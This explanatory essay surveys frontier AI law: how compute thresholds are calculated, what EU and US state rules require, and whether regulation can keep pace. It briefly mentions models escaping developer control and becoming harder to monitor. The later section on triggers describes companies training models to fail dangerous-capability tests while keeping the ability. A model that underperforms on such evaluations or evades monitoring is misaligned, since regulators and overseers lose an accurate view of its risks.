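# Whether regulation can keep pace with AI, and what a regulator has to classify

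## How AI models are built and which laws now cover them

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of law that governs how companies build, sell and use AI. A recent branch deals with general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program, answer questions and handle images. Lawmakers have concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, lists seven as of May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois now have laws that cover such models. Developers replace these models within months, so each law needs a way to identify models that did not exist when legislators wrote it.

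### From pretraining to use

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. AGORA's archive copy of California's frontier law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

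Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining. They run an enormous body of text through the model, one fragment, or *token*, at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well. Developers measure this with perplexity, which falls as prediction improves.

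The main expense is arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For the usual kind of language model there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For models that use only part of their weights on each token, N counts only the active part. Two of the six operations compute the prediction, and four work out how to change the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold in EU law. If N × D were ten times larger, the total would be just under 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations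 for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same proportionality, and treat training compute as something a model's provider can estimate without much trouble.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to measure than for the developer, which has the logs. The data centre's owner, often a different company, knows how many chips ran and for how long, so it could calculate an upper limit on the computation, but it doesn't routinely see the model or the data. Everyone else depends on estimates or on what the developer publishes. Sexton, drawing on figures from the research group Epoch AI, could report only that a handful of models "are believed" to have passed 10^26 FLOP.

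Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come next. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a mechanical check, such as whether software passes its tests. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the attempts and to update the weights, and staff need time to design tasks and graders that reward the right thing. It is harder to recognise from outside than pretraining, because chips that generate practice attempts do much the same work as chips that answer customers. California's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 total. The New York State Senate's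 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat that wording.

Before release, the developer tests the model, and its own staff may already be using it, which is called internal deployment. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes how developers test at this stage for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and compare the results with thresholds that each company sets for itself. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test some models before release, by agreement with the developer.

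Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it answers a query or carries out a task, roughly 2 × N operations per token. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training did. The compute per question varies, because a developer or customer can let the model write out a long chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and keep the best one. Whoever runs the model can record all of this, but a customer sees only the output and the bill. The state laws count the compute used to train the model and later modify it, but not the compute the finished model uses to serve customers.

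Developers can also train a model through distillation, in which they send many prompts to a capable model, collect the replies, and train a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability at lower cost, and training it can take little compute. If its developer uses a public interface, the larger model's owner sees the queries but may not be able to tell them from those of ordinary customers. PYMNTS, introducing an analysis by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, described New York's original frontier law as also covering distilled models. The amended definition has no clause covering them.

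### Models, systems and the people answerable for them

To become a product, an AI model needs at least an interface and usually other software too. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a guide from New Zealand's innovation agency, explains that the EU distinguishes a general-purpose AI *model* from a general-purpose AI *system*, which combines a model with other components such as hardware, software and a user interface. One model can be part of many systems, such as a chatbot, a bank's customer-service line and a coding agent that opens files and runs commands. Engineers call the software that gives a model such tools a harness. Sexton gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples, and adds that rules written for models will not cover these systems, which pose risks of their own.

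A developer's control over a model also depends on who holds the weights. The weights of a proprietary model stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send in queries and receive answers. The developer can monitor for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, run them privately and train them further. The developer then cannot see how people use the model or recall the copies. EU law exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk. Downloadable weights alone don't qualify a model for the exemption, because the Commission's guidelines also set conditions on the licence and rule out charging for the model.

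Different organisations often build and use the same model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU's legal definitions of these roles. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a transcription tool is a deployer. A *downstream provider*, which builds a system around its own or another company's model, may stand between the two.

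(A warning about vocabulary: the American state laws use "deploy" for something else. There it means making a frontier model available to third parties, which is what a developer does on release day. The hospital deploys AI in the European sense and not in the Californian one. In what follows, "developer" means the company that trains the model and "deployer" the organisation that uses a system.)

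### Trigger, duty and enforcer

Any rule about AI has three parts. The trigger is the condition that brings a model, a company or a use under the rule. The duty is what the rule requires, and the enforcer is the body that can act when someone doesn't comply. In California's SB 53, training a model with more than 10^26 operations is a trigger, publishing a safety framework is a duty, and the state's Attorney General is the enforcer. Most of what follows concerns the trigger, because it determines who is subject to the duty.

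| Regime | What it covers | Main duty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | General-purpose models (as a guide, above 10^23 FLOP); stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; for systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
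| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; stricter rules for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | As California, plus a filed disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
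| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As California, plus a yearly independent audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency | Signed; disclosure filing from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| United Kingdom | No statutory trigger for frontier models | None; testing by agreement with developers | None | No frontier law | Rijo |

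### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for the other two state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), it builds on a report by academics he had convened, who summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

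The law defines two tiers of developer, based on the computation used to train a model and the company's revenue. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Developers in both tiers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police,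 within 24 hours.

A large developer must also write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from internal use of the model. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It must also include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports, and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

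"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include biased hiring decisions or fake images, which other laws cover.

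SB 53 does not require a licence or government approval before release. The company sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework, for missing or misleading documents, and for failing to report incidents. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties. A separate part of the law bars retaliation against employees who work on safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act.

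### The other regimes

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word and added more duties. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2027, large frontier developers will need a current disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including reporting requirements. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

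Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with what Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, identifies as the first state AI law to require an independent audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted versions of the published documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer then publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

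The EU rules cover much smaller models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. The guide figure for identifying one is 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which the Commission estimates corresponds to a model of about one billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards. The figure is indicative, so a model trained on 10^24 FLOP still falls outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech. At 10^25 FLOP the Act presumes systemic risk, and Rijo notes that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

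The model rules are one chapter of a larger statute, which also regulates AI systems by their use. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. Enforcement of the model rules began a few days later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, order changes or have a model withdrawn, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

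The United States has no federal counterpart. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that the government did not regulate the development of frontier models and that CAISI worked with developers on a voluntary basis. The United Kingdom also relies on voluntary cooperation. Its government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and its AI Security Institute examines models that companies agree to submit, but a developer that declines to take part does not break any British statute on frontier AI.

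## The argument that law cannot keep pace with AI

The oldest of the frontier AI laws, the EU's AI Act, dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced every model that was then at the frontier. Facts like this support a common argument that AI regulation is bound to fall behind:

1. AI changes substantially within months.
2. Laws take years to make.
3. A rule written for an earlier state of the technology fails when the technology moves on.
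4. No means of revising the rule is fast enough to prevent that failure.
5. So regulation cannot keep pace with AI.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for every kind of rule. The evidence that AI changes quickly is strong, and the evidence that legislatures are slow is fairly strong. The claim that rules fail when the technology changes is much weaker, since it applies far better to a rule that names a particular number or test than to a rule against fraud. "Keep pace" is also vague, because a law can keep up in one respect and fall behind in another.

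### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. In the influential *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology was accelerating while the institutions overseeing it were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures take up only a few issues each session, often after a disaster, and may not return to a subject for decades. American agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can last for years. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

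Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote that this mismatch leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight.

In 1990 the US Congress set requirements for states with polluted air that grew heavier the further a state exceeded the ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. But the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it in 1997, the scale of requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

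The other example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, the courts refused to let them, and Congress didn't update the law until 1996.

Congress could have avoided the ozone problem in 1990 by writing "the current standard" instead of a number. The Delaney Clause failed because it left regulators no discretion. Both cases support the idea that rules go out of date, but they also suggest that how soon depends partly on how legislators write them. Regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology, as Andrew Askland observes in the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the volume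 that contains Marchant's chapter. The numbered argument requires the stronger claim that regulations always do this.

Marchant did not go that far. The chapter ends with remedies such as periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Marchant also conceded that slow law has benefits. People can plan around stable rules, and a government that had regulated nanotechnology in 2011 would have been guessing at its risks.

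### Four things that "keeping pace" can mean

A rule can keep up with a technology in at least four respects:

- The wording stays apt. California's threshold of 10^26 operations will mean the same thing in ten years, whatever models look like by then.
- The right systems stay covered. The same threshold could miss a dangerous model that a developer produced cheaply by distillation, even though the wording is as clear as ever.
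- The regulator's knowledge stays current. Officials need to know what the newest models can do, including models that the public cannot yet use.
- Enforcement arrives in time. The Microsoft judges had a workable statute and a full record of the facts, but they were ruling on software that was already obsolete.

Careful drafting can greatly improve the wording. The other three need continuing work after the law passes, because someone has to check which systems the rule still covers, collect information, and act on it.

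### How fast AI changes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that AI models went in four years from struggling to write a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, expects such progress to continue.

Another measure is how AI progress compares with forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made this comparison over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress.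 Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months would have done well.

Todd, who expected faster progress than most, also underestimated it. Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

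A legislator who had consulted the best general forecasters in early 2025 would therefore have prepared for much weaker AI than what arrived. But Todd also made a broader claim, which has held up so far, that pretraining, reinforcement learning, more inference compute, and better software for running models as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. It was easier to foresee how developers would improve their models than how quickly. This matters for drafting, since a law can allow for agents in general without predicting what they will be able to do when it takes effect.

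People also adopt new AI products quickly. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years and Facebook four and a half. A regulator that waits to see how a product behaves in limited use may have little time to observe it.

### How long a law takes

The AI Act is the best-documented case of slow lawmaking on AI.

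| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, without a definition of general-purpose AI |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems, due in April 2025 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act after a dispute over frontier models in the final weeks |
| July–August 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and enters into force on 1 August |
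| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin; the standards bodies miss a second deadline |
| Mid-2026 | The Council and Parliament adopt an amendment that postpones the high-risk duties |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models begins |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, 16 months late |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year late |

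The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their purpose, so a system for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. It had no obvious category for a model that could do either job, and ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. The technology did get ahead of the rule in this case, as people who think law cannot keep pace would predict, but the rule was still a draft, and the Council and Parliament filled the gap by adding a chapter on general-purpose models.

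That late chapter has applied since August 2025, while the high-risk duties, planned from the start, still do not apply. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), a briefing the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to missing technical standards. New kinds of AI were not the main cause. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without standards, it has to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements mean in practice. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead referred companies to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption.

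International standards are also slow to develop. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meserole noted that the AI risk management standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, took four to five years to develop, and thought this far too long. The whole advance in programming that Amodei describes took about the same time.

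Postponing the rules may not help if they are wrong. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the 2026 amendment was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

California moved faster. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2024. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, about 15 months after the veto. That figure somewhat understates the time needed, since legislators had introduced the vetoed bill in early 2024 and SB 53 drew on both that debate and an expert report. SB 53 also required less of companies, which made it easier to pass. Even so, the whole process took about two years, and New York and Illinois then adapted the text into bills that their governors signed in March and July 2026. "Laws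 take years" is a fair description of the EU, and of the US Congress, which has not passed a frontier AI law, but a state that can borrow a text needs much less time.

### Whether a rule fails when the technology moves

Much of the law that applies to AI companies doesn't mention AI. Deceiving someone for gain is fraud, whether the lie comes from a letter or a cloned voice. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. What counts as reasonable changes with knowledge and practice. If careful developers now run a safety test that nobody had thought of in 2023, a court can take that into account without a new statute. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the injuries the product causes, often even if the maker wasn't careless.

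These rules are strong evidence against the claim that a rule must fail when the technology changes. Some are centuries old, and their wording has survived the railway and the internet. But they have gaps. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. An injured person may be unable to show what went wrong when the evidence is in the developer's logs. A lawsuit normally comes after the harm, can take as long as the Microsoft case did, and cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay. The wording of general law lasts well and its coverage is reasonably good, but it doesn't keep officials informed about new models, and its remedies often come late.

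A disclosure duty also goes out of date more slowly than a technical standard. SB 53 leaves the choice of safety tests to the developer, so when researchers invent a better test, the developer can adopt it and describe it in the next version of its framework. A statute that prescribed a particular test would need an amendment.

Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules supports this distinction. Amodei writes that when a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, 95 percent of the compliance effort will very likely go to requirements of little importance, while some of the biggest risks will be missing from the list. The 95 percent figure is illustrative. But Anthropic wrote its rules with full access to its own models and still failed to anticipate what would matter. A legislature would have less information and would find its mistakes harder to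 correct.

SB 53's disclosure rules use a fixed compute threshold and define catastrophic risk by a fixed list of harms. Both can become outdated even if the duty to publish does not. Developers also write the documents themselves, so officials who can't check them will know only what the company knows and chooses to tell them, and publication alone doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

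*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article covering forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators of older technologies often started late and then succeeded. Countries had millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Regulators could catch up because they already knew the pollutants the new cars emitted and could write rules to target them, whatever the engine design. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

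General-purpose AI is only partly like these cases. Some of its risks are familiar, such as fraud and computer intrusion, and only a few companies train frontier models. But anyone can copy an open-weight model. The article also finds that risks are hardest to manage when they come from new causes or from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI well. It warns that late regulation counts as a success only where the damage is gradual and reversible. An engineered epidemic would leave regulators much less opportunity to catch up than car pollution does, because a polluted city can recover once the cars are cleaner.

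### Acting too early or too late

Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would have to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to control in its early stages, when too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

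Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) sets out this argument as a formal dilemma. Early attempts to control a technology fail because predictions of its effects are unreliable, and attempts that wait for the effects fail because the technology has by then become too rigid to change. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. The effects are now known, but changing the car means changing the many other things that have come to depend on it.

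Collingridge still thought control was possible. Since mistakes are inevitable, he advised decision-makers to prefer decisions where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers have neglected other parts of his advice, such as keeping several technical options open so that society doesn't depend on any one of them.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If prediction were impossible, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible option. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees, so most technologies spend a long time between complete ignorance and complete rigidity. That seems right for AI in 2026. Nobody can list all the effects of the next generation of models, but governments know far more about models' ability to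 find security flaws than they did two years ago.

AI policy has its own version of the problem, the "evidence dilemma". As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it, governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, and those that delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma because it makes companies produce the evidence that later rules will need. In Collingridge's terms, a disclosure duty is fairly easy to correct. If it requires the wrong information, the main loss is the cost of the paperwork.

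Amodei also defends starting with disclosure but argues that this stage is over. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so detailed legislation was likely to impose pointless work and miss the real risks. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for this reason, and Anthropic later supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei writes that the situation changed when models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues likewise report that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

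Amodei now wants binding rules modeled on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei fears that even the measures governments are now considering are "at least a year out of step" with AI, but opposes stricter controls until stronger evidence of danger appears. The rules would apply to his own company, Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted renewed accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

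Opponents of early rules can argue that if legislatures seldom return to a subject, an early mistake will last. The Delaney Clause remained law for 38 years, most of them after scientists knew that its assumptions were wrong. Early rules can also push an industry towards inferior technology, because companies invest in whatever the rules favour. And regulators often lack the information to weigh costs against benefits, a point Amodei grants and associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. On this view, a government should wait to regulate until it understands the risk well, and accept some harm in the meantime, because it can respond to new harms more easily than it can repeal a bad statute.

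Both sides accept that law is slow and hard to change. They disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo, and the answer depends on the rule and the harm. Requiring a large company to publish a safety framework costs it little, even if the requirement proves unnecessary. An unnecessary power to block models could keep useful products from the public for years, and officials could abuse it to favour particular companies, which is why Amodei's plan calls for safeguards against political favouritism. Waiting is reasonable where the likely harm is small or reversible, such as a bad chatbot answer that a company can correct, but much harder to defend where a single failure could kill thousands of people. Croy's objection applies here too, because both sides have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

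### Revision and enforcement

The EU's recent amendment to its AI Act is evidence against the premise that no revision is fast enough. The Commission proposed the amendment, which postponed the high-risk duties, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Eight months is a long time in AI, but it is far less than the three years the original Act needed. This speed may not be typical, because the EU faced a deadline and a delay is probably easier to agree on than a new obligation. Legislatures can also let an agency update parts of a law without passing a new one. Verfassungsblog describes the EU's use of "delegated acts" for this purpose, which the Parliament or the Council can still block.

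Enforcement has lagged behind the text of the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Act already applied to both companies, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for more than three months, but it was still collecting this information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

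## What a legal definition has to do to have effect

A regulator can't enforce a rule against a company without showing that the rule covers it, and the company needs to know whether it is covered in order to comply. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, when a definition's boundary is unclear, some companies take on duties they never had and others break the law by accident. A clear boundary can also be in the wrong place. A law against catastrophic risk is over-inclusive if it makes the developer of a harmless translation model file safety reports, and under-inclusive if it misses a model that can help someone build a weapon.

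### Six tests for a trigger

American law limits the lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study that Governor Newsom requested before SB 53, mention this limit as an example of a threshold based on a property of the product. It is an unusually good trigger, because it does well on six tests:

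1. It follows the danger. The more lead a toy contains, the more it can harm a child.
2. It can be known before the danger arises. The manufacturer can test the toy before selling it.
3. It can be measured. Laboratories agree on how to measure lead.
4. It is hard to game. The practical way to get under the limit is to use less lead, which is the purpose of the law.
5. An outsider can check it. Anyone can buy the toy and send it to a laboratory.
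6. It can be revised. If doctors find that smaller amounts do harm, lawmakers can lower the number, and laboratories can go on measuring as before.

Even this limit is slightly arbitrary, since a toy with 99 parts per million is about as harmful as one with 101. Bommasani and colleagues note that all thresholds have this problem, because most risks vary continuously.

Nobody has found a property of AI models that works as well as lead does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) includes a first attempt to rate five candidates, including loss and effective compute. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms, so that a more efficient training run counts for more.

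| Measure | Follows the danger | Known in advance | Easy to measure | Hard to game | Outsider can check | How often it needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes, before training | High | High | High | Medium |
| Loss | Medium to high | Only after training | Medium to high | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Only after training | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
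| Effective compute | Medium to high | Only after training | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | Sometimes before release | High | High | Medium | High |

Training compute scores best on practicality but only moderately on how well it tracks danger. Some of its marks also look generous now. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that developers were shifting computation from training to use, and that distillation complicated the accounting. They also thought that outsiders could verify training compute only by monitoring or operating the computers. The last column covers how often a measure needs updating, which depends on the technology. This differs slightly from the sixth test, which concerns how easily officials can update the measure under the law.

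Definitions based on features of the company or the use have the same problem. An accountant can check a company's revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of what its models can do. Using a model to choose between job applicants creates an obvious risk of discrimination, but the model's developer may not know about that use until a customer begins it.

Part of the difficulty is that the tests conflict. A model's capabilities become clear only during and after training, and the harm it causes also depends on who gets access to it and what safeguards are in place. Before training, a regulator can therefore only predict how dangerous a model will be, and a trigger based on that prediction will match the actual danger imperfectly. But waiting for better evidence rules out some duties. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, a government can hardly expect a developer to handle its training data in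 a particular way if the developer learns only after releasing the model that the rule applies.

Making a trigger hard to game can similarly make it hard for outsiders to check. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to use classified tests of models' ability in cyber operations to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the questions secret makes it hard for developers to train models on them, but it also leaves researchers and journalists with no way to tell whether officials labeled a model correctly.

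A legal definition's effect depends a good deal on whether outsiders can check who it covers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. That may be why the law failed, since so many companies concluded that they had nothing to report.

Every available trigger fails at least one test, so legislators have to decide which failures they can accept, depending on the duty. A trigger that companies can apply early and cheaply may be good enough for a disclosure duty, but a power to block a model's release needs one that corresponds much more closely to the danger.

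### The chain from compute to capability to risk

A compute threshold measures risk indirectly. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. *Legal Considerations* therefore describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies easily become disconnected from their purpose.

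A simple calculation shows why an extra layer matters. Suppose that the correlation between compute and capability is 0.8, and the correlation between capability and risk is 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) If both relationships are linear, and compute affects risk only through capability, then the correlation between compute and risk is

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Squaring this gives about 0.23, so differences in compute would account for less than a quarter of the variation in risk, even though both links looked fairly strong.

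The links can also weaken once a law depends on them. Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", applies to each link in a different way.

Compute has been a useful guide to capability because developers bought it to make their models more capable. A legal threshold gives them a reason to get the same capability with less compute. They can distil a larger model, choose better training data, or let a smaller model reason for longer when it answers. They can also stop training early. A developer that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop at 0.99 × 10^26 and lose very little capability. Developers would do some of this without any law, because compute is expensive. The link between compute and capability would therefore drift anyway, but a threshold makes the drift worse for models near it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

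If a legal definition relies on tests for dangerous abilities, a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model do badly on them. It could train the model to refuse or fail the test questions while leaving the underlying ability intact, so that a customer could recover the ability with a little fine-tuning. It could also submit the model without the tools that make it effective. A model's risk also depends on who can use it, so a strong model available only to a few vetted scientists may pose less risk than a weaker one that anyone can download.

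A definition based directly on risk would avoid both proxies and could exclude models that are very capable but demonstrably safe. *Legal Considerations* describes this as the main advantage of such a definition, but adds that risk is even harder to measure than capability.

### What "or" and "and" do to a definition

A definition's logical form affects which mistakes it produces. A condition is *sufficient* if the rule covers every model that meets it, and *necessary* if the rule covers only models that meet it.

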